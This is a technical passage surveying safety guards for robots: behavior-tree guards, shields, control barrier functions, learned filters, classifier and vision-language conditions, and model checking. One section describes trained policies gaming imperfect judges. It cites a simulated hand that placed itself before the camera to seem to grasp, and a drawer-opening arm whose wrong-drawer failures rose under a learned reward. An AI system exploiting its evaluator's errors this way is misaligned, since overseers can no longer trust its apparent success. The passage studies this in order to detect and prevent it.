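If a tree has several guards, their order matters too. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) ranks hazards by automotive safety integrity level, a standard rating of how critical a road-vehicle hazard is, so that the tree handles the most critical one first.

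*Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020) puts a battery check to the left of an adaptive decision-maker and claims that safety guarantees "can easily be added" this way. Tick order guarantees only that the check comes first. Colledanchise and Ögren's proof for a similar battery guard also relies on limits on how much charge the robot needs to return to its charger and how fast the other branches can drain the battery. Their robot can never be more than 100 distance units from its charger, and driving that far uses 10% of the battery. The guard takes over at 20%, and the other branches can lower the charge by less than five percentage points per tick. The guard therefore always starts with at least 15%, and the robot reaches the charger with at least 5%.

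This guard also avoids the loop at the charger without a charging flag, because it uses the robot's position instead. It returns Success above 20% charge when the robot is away from the charger, but only at 100% when the robot is at the charger. The drawback is that any task that takes the robot past the charger has to wait for a full charge.

### When the guard has to fire

Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at its top speed of 2 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and ticks its tree ten times a second. It needs

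*v*²/(2*a*) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m

to stop. It also covers 0.2 m between two ticks, so a robot that is barely outside the threshold at one tick may be 0.2 m inside it at the next. The threshold must therefore be at least 2.2 m. With a threshold of 2 m, which allows only for the braking distance, the robot can still hit the wall at 0.6 m/s.

A guard set at 1 m fires on every approach, but the robot still hits the wall every time, at 1.4 to 1.5 m/s. A test that only checks whether the guard fired would not detect this failure.

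Delays increase the required threshold. If the distance reading is 0.3 seconds old, the robot needs another 0.6 m. A tree that ticks only once a second needs a threshold of 4 m. If the obstacle is a forklift that can drive into a stopped robot, no threshold is enough for a guard that only brakes.

The recovery action can also leave the robot stuck. If it only brakes, the robot stops next to the wall, where "more than 2.2 m away" remains false, and the tree returns Running forever. If the recovery action backs away instead, the robot can never deliver anything to a shelf on that wall.

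A condition that takes speed into account solves this. For a robot that can also accelerate at 1 m/s², the threshold is

*v*²/2 + 0.2*v* + 0.01,

which covers one tick of full acceleration followed by full braking. At 1 m/s this is 0.71 m, and at rest it is only 1 cm, so the robot can approach the shelf slowly.

The tree still checks only the present state, but the designer has built the prediction into the condition. The designer has to derive such a formula for every hazard. In the earlier example, the condition would have to include the slope beside the unsafe area.

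A program can derive some of these conditions. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method that builds the tree from formulas and blocks every transition that would leave a computed safe set.

### Shields that plan ahead

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before learning starts, in four steps:

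1. The designer writes a safety formula in linear temporal logic. A program translates it into an automaton, which tracks whether the run so far obeys the formula.
2. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It may be crude, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
3. The program combines the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens next and the controller chooses an action. It then computes the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
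4. In each state, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

Their example is a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 liters and bring the tank to its limit. When the tank is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because the tank could otherwise lose 3 liters before a closed valve may open again. A simple guard with the condition "below 100 liters" would trigger only when the tank was already full.

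A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, as with action masking. A post-posed shield replaces the policy's choice only if it is unsafe. It also works with a trained policy that can't be changed.

The shield can interfere less than a guard because it checks one particular action. Suppose the robot is 0.65 m from the wall at 1 m/s. If it keeps its speed for one tick, it will have 0.55 m left and need 0.5 m to stop, so a shield lets it continue. If the policy chooses to accelerate, the robot will need about 0.6 m to stop and have less than 0.55 m left, so the shield blocks the action. The guard with the 0.71 m threshold takes over in both cases.

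A shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any run that contradicts the model counts as won, because the controller only has to be correct in environments that fit the model. If the tank springs a leak that the model rules out, and the shield's observations reveal the contradiction, the shield permits every action from then on. A tree could respond better, with a guard that stops the robot when the model no longer fits.

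### Shields with probabilities

When every action carries some risk, a shield that permits only actions certain to be safe may forbid all of them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore present software that computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of an eventual safety violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits all actions with a risk below a chosen threshold. If no action is below the threshold, it permits those with the lowest risk.

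The threshold applies to each action, not to the whole run. Suppose the agent can stay beside a lava pit, where each step carries a 1% chance of slipping in, or walk away at any time. A shield with a 1% threshold allows it to stay each time, and after 100 steps the probability that it has slipped in is about 63%.

The software needs a model of the environment, which Pranger and Könighofer say can take considerable effort and expertise to write. It also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces. But the model can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, so a shield for a robot with a camera might need only positions and speeds.

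Other researchers estimate the model or the safe set from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as the agent gathers experience, and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration. The agent can only learn whether a forbidden action is safe by trying it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) replaces its current shield only when a new one passes a statistical test, but the designer must supply an initial safe set.

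### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes safety with a number *h*(*x*) that is at least 0 in every safe state. *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions* (2020) gives the rule for choosing a control command *u*:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of *h* may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling when it reaches 0, so the robot never leaves the safe set. For the robot and the wall, a suitable *h* is the distance *d* minus the braking distance, *d* − *v*²/2. With α(*h*) = *h*, the rule limits the acceleration to *h*/*v* − 1. At 2 m/s the robot may no longer accelerate 4 m from the wall, must brake at half strength at 3 m and at full strength at 2 m.

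This is smoother than a guard that switches from normal driving to full braking, but the designer needs the equations of motion and a suitable *h*. If *h* is only the distance to the wall, its rate of change is −*v*, which the robot cannot alter instantly, so it may reach a state where no command satisfies the rule. The guarantee also assumes continuous control, so a robot that ticks ten times a second needs an extra margin.

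### Learned safety filters

When a robot has too many variables for a computed shield, researchers train a network to judge whether an action is safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests two such filters, both with a learned fallback policy that tries to avoid failure. The value-based filter uses a network's estimate of whether the state is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and permits the action only if the robot ends up in a state known to be safe, which for the paper's simulated car is a standstill. This check requires an accurate simulator but not an accurate network, because a poor fallback policy only makes the filter more cautious.

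Filters also differ in what they do when they find no safe action. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the closest action that its network classifies as safe, and uses the fallback policy if the search fails. *FAITH* (2026) trains a second network to correct actions directly. If no action passes the safety check, its training objective still favors actions with a low danger estimate. FAITH's guarantee holds only to the extent that its networks are accurate.

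Excessive caution can also hurt performance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a training term that discourages the filter from changing actions was removed, the filter remained reliable but the controller performed worse.

### The four methods side by side

| | Guard subtree | Computed shield | Control barrier function | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
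| What the designer supplies | A condition and a recovery action | A safety formula and a finite model | Equations of motion and a function *h* | A simulator or recorded experience |
| Foresight | Whatever the designer builds into the condition | Computed from the model | Built into *h* | Learned |
| Guarantee holds if | The margin covers one tick and recovery works from there | The model allows everything that really happens | The equations are right and control is nearly continuous | The network is right, or the simulator is, for a rollout |
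| If no safe action exists | Recovery action runs anyway | Lowest-risk action, if risks are known | No command satisfies the rule | Fallback policy or lowest estimated danger |
| Effect on the policy | Interrupts it, often for many ticks | Removes or replaces single actions | Adjusts commands near the limit | Replaces single actions |
| Readability | A few nodes in the tree | Short formula, large computed table | One formula | A neural network |

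A designer can read a guard's priority and recovery action from the tree, but not whether it triggers early enough, because an obstacle threshold of 1 m looks as sensible as one of 2.2 m. For the water tank shield, a reader can check the rule more easily than the individual decisions, since the formula has only four parts but the game used to compute the shield has 602 states.

A guard can also start a new activity, such as driving to a charger or surfacing and waiting for help, whereas a shield mostly corrects the current one. A designer can combine the two by placing a shield between the active leaf and the motors and using the guard for longer recoveries.

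### What a policy learns from its guard

A policy that trains with a guard may come to rely on it. If a leaf earns more reward the sooner it reaches a shelf, its best strategy may be to drive at full speed until the speed-aware guard brakes for it. If an engineer later removes the guard or lowers its threshold, the robot drives into the shelf.

Whether the policy learns to avoid unsafe proposals depends on the reward it receives after an intervention. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two choices for a post-posed shield. If the policy receives the ordinary reward of the replacement action, an unsafe proposal is not penalized and can be part of the best policy. If the policy is punished for unsafe proposals, it learns to avoid them, but it is not guaranteed to avoid them all. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

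Punishing a policy for unsafe proposals can also make it too cautious. In one of their grid worlds, a robot had to visit two regions in order without hitting another agent. The punished policies settled on a longer route than necessary. The only policy that found the shortest route proposed three actions in order of preference, let the shield pick the first safe one, and received no punishment.

In a tree, the time a guard takes can replace the penalty. If the interrupted leaf's clock keeps running during recovery, a leaf that triggers the guard often arrives later and earns less reward. The training data must also record the action the robot executed, as in the football example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same advice for shields.

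*Turning Safety into Competence* uses the same filter in training and operation so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. A policy that does not account for its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this led to chattering.

The designer can also train the policy to copy the corrections. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates between training steps that improve task performance and steps that move the policy toward the filtered actions. This should make interventions rarer, but the filter's guarantee covers only filtered actions, so the policy has no guarantee without the filter.

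A policy that has always had a good guard has never been in the states the guard prevents, so if the guard fails, the policy has to act in states it wasn't trained on.

### Shields during training and afterward

Training with a shield usually doesn't hurt final performance and often speeds up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues compared training with and without a shield in grid worlds, a driving task, the video game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

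Pranger and Könighofer found something similar on a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, where an opponent tried to catch the agent, only the shielded agent learned the task.

Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. They prove that the best policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that never fails. The theorem does not cover a guard with a fixed 2.2 m threshold, because such a guard also stops slow robots that are in no danger. A robot that has to reach the wall performs worse with this guard.

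The experiments used a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs per method. With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations during training. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. With either filter, the final rewards matched or exceeded those of the other methods.

None of these experiments tests a shield added to a finished policy, but the warehouse experiment of Rietz and colleagues did. Its mask raised the success rate of leaves trained with it, but sharply lowered the success rate of unconstrained leaves when added only after training. The general reason, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that a shield applied after the policy may force safe but poor actions in dangerous situations.

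Adding a shield late can also have little effect on reward. *Follow the STARs* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a shielded policy earns nearly the same discounted reward as the original. One condition is that the policy visits only states from which it can still meet the specification. If it visits others, the designer can constrain it to stay in such states during training and add the shield afterward. The warehouse results fit this, since the late mask barely affected leaves trained with a penalty for violations.

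## What happens to a safety guard when its condition is a learned classifier?

The guards so far have relied on quantities a robot can measure, such as distance and battery charge. No sensor directly measures whether a person is nearby, so a robot usually uses a classifier, a program that has learned from labeled examples to sort camera images or other sensor data into categories.

### What a proof about the guard covers

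*Task Planning with Belief Behavior Trees* (Safronov, Colledanchise and Natale, 2020) points out that a designer who uses ordinary condition nodes assumes the robot can observe whatever those nodes check.

In *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), *T*(*x*) is the correct answer for the sensor input *x*, and *C*(*x*) is the answer that the robot's software computes. A misperception is an input for which the two differ.

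Suppose a guard consists of the condition "Nobody nearby?" and the action Stop. The condition returns Success whenever the classifier's output *C*(*x*) is "nobody", whatever the true label *T*(*x*) is. Its success region therefore includes states in which a person is standing right in front of the robot but the classifier fails to detect them.

Colledanchise and Ögren's proof for a guarded sequence holds only if the guard keeps the robot out of the unsafe states. If the unsafe states are those in which the robot is too close to a person to stop in time, a guard that misses people does not meet this condition. The designer can still prove that the robot stops whenever the classifier labels an image as showing a person. Verifying the network itself, a topic of the next section, can show that the guard detects people reliably only if someone can define mathematically which images show a person.

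### From missed images to missed people

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s toward a person standing still, ticks ten times a second and brakes at 1 m/s², as in the earlier example with the wall. A threshold of 2.2 m covers the braking distance and one tick, and every missed detection uses up another 0.2 m. With a threshold of 2.6 m, the robot can still stop in time if it misses the person on the first two ticks within range, but not if it misses them on the first three.

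The classifier misses a person in 2% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. A robot that meets 50 people a day would then fail to stop about once in seven years.

But consecutive images show nearly the same scene. If the classifier misses a person in a dark coat against a dark wall, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. If the error lasts for the whole encounter, the probability of three misses stays at 2%. That is 20 unguarded encounters in 1,000, or one a day for this robot.

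Most errors fall between these extremes. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate missed detections with a two-state Markov chain, which switches at random between detecting an object and missing it. One parameter sets the overall share of misses and another sets how long each miss lasts on average. If a miss lasts *L* ticks on average, the probability of missing a person on three given ticks in a row is

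0.02 × (1 − 1/*L*)².

| Average length of a miss | Unguarded encounters per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.008 |
| 2 ticks | 5 |
| 10 ticks | 16 |
| Whole encounter | 20 |

The share of missed images is 2% in every row, so the tester cannot distinguish the rows by testing on unrelated images and has to count encounters instead.

Errors also cluster in certain conditions. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) analyzes a surveillance video in which the software undercounts people more often once they walk into a dark area. Suppose a tenth of all encounters happen in the dark, where the classifier misses 20% of images, and it misses none elsewhere. The overall rate is again 2%. Even if the errors in the dark are independent of each other, the probability of three misses in a row is now 0.1 × 0.2³, or 0.8 in 1,000, a hundred times the first estimate.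 Salay and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the error rate for each such condition, along with a limit on how often the condition occurs.

A tracker that stores recent detections can compensate for a few missed ones. In a driving example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each detection independently had a 2% chance of failing, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be about 10⁻²⁴. If the error instead lasted as long as the car was in view, the probability would be 2%, and the tracker would only delay the crash.

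### False alarms

A classifier also reports people who are not there. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) does not count such errors as critical to safety, but notes that they can cause unnecessary braking and evasive maneuvers.

In a behavior tree, each false alarm also preempts the running leaf. If the classifier raises one on 1% of ticks, a leaf that needs ten seconds has a 37% chance of finishing without an interruption. A learned leaf may then have to resume from a state it never trained on. False alarms also violate an assumption of the convergence theorem, because they take the robot out of the leaf's convergence set whatever the leaf does.

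The designer can require three detections in a row before the guard fires. This almost eliminates independent false alarms, but it delays every real stop by at least two ticks, or 0.4 m of travel. Stopping at the first detection and resuming only after, say, ten clear readings is safer. A single false alarm then stops the robot for at least a second, but a brief miss no longer makes a stopped robot drive toward the person in front of it.

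Neither rule helps with a persistent false alarm. If the classifier mistakes a poster for a person, the robot stops in front of the poster and the tree returns Running until somebody intervenes.

### Training toward the classifier's errors

The classifier's error rate also depends on where the robot goes, and training changes that. If a guard's interruptions slow a leaf down, the leaf earns more reward by avoiding them. It can do so only by staying out of danger if the condition is exact, but if the condition is a classifier, it can also go where the classifier misses people.

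Suppose a delivery earns 100 points and each tick subtracts one. The robot can drive down a lit aisle or a dark one. Both take 40 ticks, and a person is working in each. If the classifier detects the person, the guard makes the robot wait 30 ticks; otherwise the robot drives past without stopping.

| | Miss rate | Expected time | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit aisle | 2% | 69.4 ticks | 30.6 |
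| Dark aisle | 40% | 58 ticks | 42 |

Training favors the dark aisle, where unguarded encounters are twenty times as common. This happens even if the policy has no information about the classifier. The 2% figure measured in the lit aisle before training no longer describes the robot's encounters.

A large enough penalty for collisions can reverse the preference. If one unguarded pass in ten ends in a collision, the risk is 0.2% in the lit aisle and 4% in the dark one, and the penalty has to exceed 300 points. The program also has to detect collisions from the simulator's true state. If it uses the same classifier instead, it won't penalize the robot for hitting a person the classifier missed.

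The aisles example is hypothetical, but trained systems have exploited errors in a judge's perception. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a simulated robot hand that learned to grasp from human ratings of video clips. It placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes the same risk when a classifier provides the reward. The policy can reach states that are unlike the classifier's training examples and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. According to the paper, only failure examples that cover the entire state space can rule this out in advance, so its method asks a person to label some states during training.

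The most direct measurements come from *CriticHack*, whose stacking experiments with a learned video reward came up earlier. In another of its tasks, a simulated arm had to open the middle one of several drawers. Before training it succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the wrong drawer instead in 14.1%. The researchers trained it further with different rewards:

| Source of the reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
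|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true state | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, a learned video model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The recipe in the last row works much like a learned postcondition, because it ends the episode once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In related runs, this test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes.

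The effect carried over to a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% after training with the true state.

Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. The researchers use average scores to explain why training made both successes and wrong-drawer runs more common. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. A small amount of training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it competes with.

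This suggests a test to run before training. The developer runs the untrained policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and checks whether any undesirable outcome scores above that average. The test's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's studies, and seven of them were made before training began.

None of these experiments involved training a policy behind a guard in a behavior tree, so applying the result to guards is an inference. But the same comparison can be made for guards. In the aisle example, a run with a missed person returns 60 points and a run with a stop returns 30, so misses would score above the average in either aisle.

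Classifier errors can also affect a policy trained without a reward. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) explains that robots often label their own recorded runs as successes or failures. A failure mislabeled as a success then becomes an example for the next policy to imitate.

### Conditions answered by vision-language models

Many recent systems use a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that answers written questions about images, instead of training a classifier for each condition.

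In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, Wake, Kanehira and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a café robot's behavior tree, including conditions such as "cup contains liquid", and then check those conditions against camera images. The robot had to clear two cups from a table and empty any that still contained liquid. It chose the right branch in 8 of 10 runs. In the other two, GPT-4o classified an empty, coffee-stained cup as full. These errors were harmless because the robot only tried to pour out an empty cup, but the opposite error would have put a full cup in the trash.

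Larger tests show that average accuracy can hide errors concentrated in a few conditions. *SkillWrapper* (2025) uses GPT-5 to judge conditions for a planner on two robots, with 98.5% accuracy on one and 86.7% on the other. On the second robot, four of the six conditions were right every time, while "gripper empty" and "holding" were right only 60% of the time. All the errors involved one sponge, probably because its color was close to that of the background. Accuracy on these two conditions was 100% from a nearby camera and 80% from one farther away. The image sets were small, but an error tied to one object is the kind that persists from tick to tick.

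Results from other systems vary widely. *TrySee* (2026) reports about 50% for a VLM's yes-or-no checks in specialized domains, which is chance level, before the researchers added a module that marks the relevant objects in the image. *CARE* (2026) reports 96% on a task with many types of object, using predefined 3D checks instead of a classifier trained for the task. The learned detectors in *RoboCat* (2023) were about 90% accurate, so the researchers judged the final results by eye.

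In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) built a tree for a smoothie-making robot in which a VLM checks each action by comparing images from before and after it. If the check fails, the robot tries again, up to three times, and then calls for help. They did not measure the accuracy of these checks separately, but they point out that a false Failure wastes at most the remaining attempts, while a false Success lets the tree continue with a step missing and no limit on the damage. They therefore recommend returning Failure when the VLM is uncertain.

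Their robot put a strawberry into the blender in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and the check is perfect, the robot succeeds within three attempts in 66% of runs and asks for help in the other 34%. If the check wrongly accepts 10% of failed attempts, the robot succeeds in 61% of runs, asks for help in 25%, and continues without the strawberry in 14%.

A classifier that returns Failure when uncertain is safe only if its condition describes what must be true for the robot to continue. With "Nobody nearby?", Failure makes the robot stop, but with "Person nearby?" it lets the robot continue, because Failure there means the way is clear.

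In both trees, the VLM checks the outcome of an action after it ends. Neither experiment tested a VLM as a guard that has to return a result on every tick while the robot is moving.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Many classifiers output a score, and the designer chooses the score above which the guard fires. If failing to stop for a person is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop whenever the probability that a person is present exceeds 1%. Setting the threshold at a score of 1% achieves this only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that a person is present in 1% of the cases that score 1%.

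Safety guards that use a language model as the classifier need extra care. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (2024) describes a condition node that compares the probabilities a language model assigns to a fixed list of answers. Probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, so a low value for "yes" may only mean that the model assigns more probability to another affirmative wording.

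Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the classifier's scores are calibrated. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses it to limit the share of dangerous situations in which a warning system fails to issue a warning. In a simple version, the designer records the classifier's scores for *n* encounters with people and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If a new encounter comes from the same mix of situations, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 1/(*n* + 1). This is 2% with 49 recorded encounters and 0.1% with 999.

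This guarantee is an average over all the sets of encounters that the designer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that conformal prediction met its bound on average, but many individual predictors did not. In the example with 49 encounters, the true miss rate has a 37% chance (0.98⁴⁹) of exceeding 2%. To be 95% sure of staying below 2%, the designer needs 149 encounters. The paper's own method, based on a statistical theory called PAC-Bayes, lets the designer limit the share of predictors that exceed their bound.

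Both calculations also assume that the encounters are independent, so 49 images of one person count as a single encounter. They further assume that the mix of situations stays the same, but more training can change it. A threshold set in lit aisles may not hold once the policy moves to dark ones, so the designer should collect the encounters with the final policy and repeat the procedure whenever the policy changes.

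An out-of-distribution detector can warn of such a change by flagging sensor readings unlike those in the classifier's training data. The detector helps only if the classifier's errors occur on such readings, and a sponge that blends into the background may not produce one.

### More sensors and repeated questions

If two sensors each miss 2% of people for unrelated reasons, both miss the same person in 0.04% of encounters. If darkness affects both, the rate can be as high as 2%, so adding a sensor that works on a different principle is more useful than adding a second camera. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (2025) combines vision, force and touch in its condition nodes to check whether a robot has screwed a cap onto a vial, with a hand-set weight for each sensor. In a weighted vote, however, the other sensors can outweigh a correct warning. A safety guard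 should therefore fire if any one sensor raises an alarm, even though it will then also fire on each sensor's false alarms.

Asking the same model again reduces errors less than independent checks would. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) sends a VLM five rewordings of a question about the same image and takes the majority answer. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time independently, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time. But if the object is hard to see in the image, all five answers are likely to be wrong. The system therefore also checks whether the view is good enough and, if not, looks for a better one.

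Another approach is to keep a probability instead of a yes or no. *Bridging Probabilistic Inference and Behavior Trees* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a tree node that updates a belief about the hidden state of the world on every tick. The model multiplies the probabilities of successive observations, which treats them as independent once the state is known.

Assuming that a classifier's errors are independent across readings can produce false confidence in a guard. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person is nearby, and the classifier misses 2% of people and raises false alarms 1% of the time. After one "clear" reading, the probability that a person is nearby falls to about 0.2%. After three, it falls to about one in a million if the errors are independent, but stays at about 0.2% if the classifier repeats the same error on every reading.

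### A condition that can return "unknown"

Safronov and colleagues let a condition be true, false or unknown. An unknown condition returns Running, which an ordinary condition never does. It then has an operating region of its own, in which it is in control but issues no command, so the designer has to supply an action for that case. Safronov and colleagues do this with a "skipper" node, which moves on to its next child when a child returns Running:

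```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Skipper
│   │   ├── Nobody nearby?
│   │   └── Slow down and look
│   └── Stop
└── Deliver item
```

If the condition is true, the robot delivers the item. If it is false, the robot stops. If it is unknown, the robot delays the delivery, slows down and looks around. In the paper's examples, the robot turns on a light or opens a fridge to find out whether a drink is inside.

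Their planner can also calculate how likely a tree is to succeed, but it takes the probabilities of each action's outcomes as given. The guard above needs a time limit too, because the robot may never get a clear view.

The third outcome helps only if the classifier returns it when uncertain. In the café, the prompt allowed GPT-4o to answer only "Yes" or "No", so it could not answer "unknown" when it could not tell a stain from coffee. Even with a third option, a classifier that is confidently wrong does not return "unknown", and the robot does not look again.

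## What can model checking prove about a tree with learned parts?

Even if every condition detects the state of the world correctly, a tree with dozens of nodes can contain mistakes that its designer does not notice. Model checking searches for them automatically. The engineer describes the tree and its surroundings as a model with finitely many states and specifies a property that every run should have. A program called a model checker then examines every possible run of the model. It either proves that the property holds for the model or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it.

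### Two properties of the battery robot

The battery robot becomes a finite model if its position changes in steps of 10 cm and its charge in steps of half a percentage point. That gives 101 × 201 = 20,301 states. Engineers often write the properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has the same operators as the finite-trace version described earlier but judges runs that go on forever. With G for "globally" and F for "finally", two useful properties are:

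- G(*b* > 0 or *p* = 0): at every tick, the robot has some charge left or is at the charger.
- F(*p* = 10): at some tick, the robot is at the goal.

The G formula is a safety property, which rules out a bad event. A run violates it at a particular tick, when the robot stops with an empty battery. The F formula is a liveness property, which requires a good event to happen eventually. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the robot might still arrive later. To disprove it, the model checker has to find an endless run in which the robot never arrives, which it reports as a beginning followed by a loop.

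If the robot starts at the charger with 10% charge, the original tree satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. In the counterexample, the robot charges for eleven ticks and then repeats the six-tick loop at the charger forever. If it starts at the 5 m mark with 40% charge, the tree violates both properties. In the safety counterexample, the robot takes 40 ticks to reach the 9 m mark, and its battery runs out 40 ticks into the trip back.

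### From a tree to a model

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) introduced a tool that translates a behavior tree into input for the model checker nuXmv. The current version, described in *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), checks LTL formulas, invariants (conditions that must hold in every state the model can reach) and formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which can also state that at least one possible continuation satisfies a condition.

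One example is a drone that moves in a random direction on each tick. The claim that it will always eventually reach its goal is false, because it could fly north and south forever. The claim that it can always reach the goal from wherever it is is true, because some series of moves leads there from every position. LTL can express the first claim but not the second.

A tick passes through many nodes, and a direct translation makes each visit to a node a separate step of the model. BehaVerify instead computes the result of the whole tick in one step, which Serbinowska and colleagues call fastforwarding. They measured its effect on a family of test trees, with a limit of five minutes per check:

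| Nodes | CTL, step per tick | CTL, step per node | LTL, step per tick | LTL, step per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | over 300 s |
| 519 | 0.24 s | over 300 s | 13.62 s | over 300 s |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 300 s | 153.65 s | over 300 s |

The node-by-node model has to store the current node and the status of every leaf. For a tree of 263 nodes, it has about 2²²⁷ possible states, while the fastforwarded model has about 2¹⁰. With fastforwarding, the number of states depends on the tree's variables and their ranges, so a small tree with many variables can be harder to check than a large tree with few.

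The variables also need finite ranges. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*, note that a tree whose memory can hold integers of any size is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. No program can therefore answer every question about what such a tree will do.

BehaVerify also assumes that every node returns immediately and that the world changes only between ticks. On a real robot, a slow camera check can break both assumptions.

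### A bug that a memory node hid

Another tool, BT2Fiacre, translates trees into the modelling language Fiacre. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt its example of a drone controller, which has more than 30 nodes and moves the drone through a three-dimensional grid. BehaVerify took 87 seconds to confirm that the drone stays within its height limits, while BT2Fiacre timed out after five minutes.

They then checked whether the drone always lands when its battery becomes critical, and found that it does not. The tree uses nodes with memory, so once the drone has started navigating in response to a low battery, the tree resumes that navigation on the next tick and skips the battery checks. If the charge then becomes critical, the landing action never runs. Colledanchise and Ögren had warned about this danger of memory. The people who published this example had already checked it, but not for this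 property.

The rewritten tree keeps its memory in explicit variables and rechecks its conditions. This cut the height check from 87 seconds to half a second and the number of reachable states from about 7.5 million to about 95,000.

Serbinowska and colleagues were evaluating their own tool, BehaVerify, in these comparisons. The tools define some nodes differently, so the compared trees are only close equivalents, and the researchers could not get the BT2BIP toolchain to run. Their results clearly show that BehaVerify handles these trees quickly, but are weaker evidence of how slow the alternatives are.

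### Other ways to a proof

Oliver Biggar and Mohammad Zamani published an LTL framework for behavior trees in 2020. As Serbinowska and colleagues describe it, the framework expresses both the tree and the property as formulas, then checks whether any run can satisfy the tree's formula and the negation of the property. If none can, every run of the tree has the property. The framework handles only true-or-false variables, so a battery level has to become "low" or "not low". In one of its examples, a Mars rover should hibernate during a storm. BehaVerify and BT2BIP both showed that it might not, because a low-power branch can preempt hibernation.

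A theorem prover shows that a property holds at the start and that no step can break it. It does this without enumerating states, so it also works for infinite models. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) uses this method, converting trees into specifications in Event-B, a language for proofs of this kind.

A property may hold in every run and still be too weak to prove by induction. A battery robot at the 5 m mark with 0.5% charge satisfies "some charge left or at the charger" but violates it one tick later. The designer has to find a stronger condition that excludes this state and that every step preserves. For the repaired robot, the set *C̄* from the convergence proof is such a condition.

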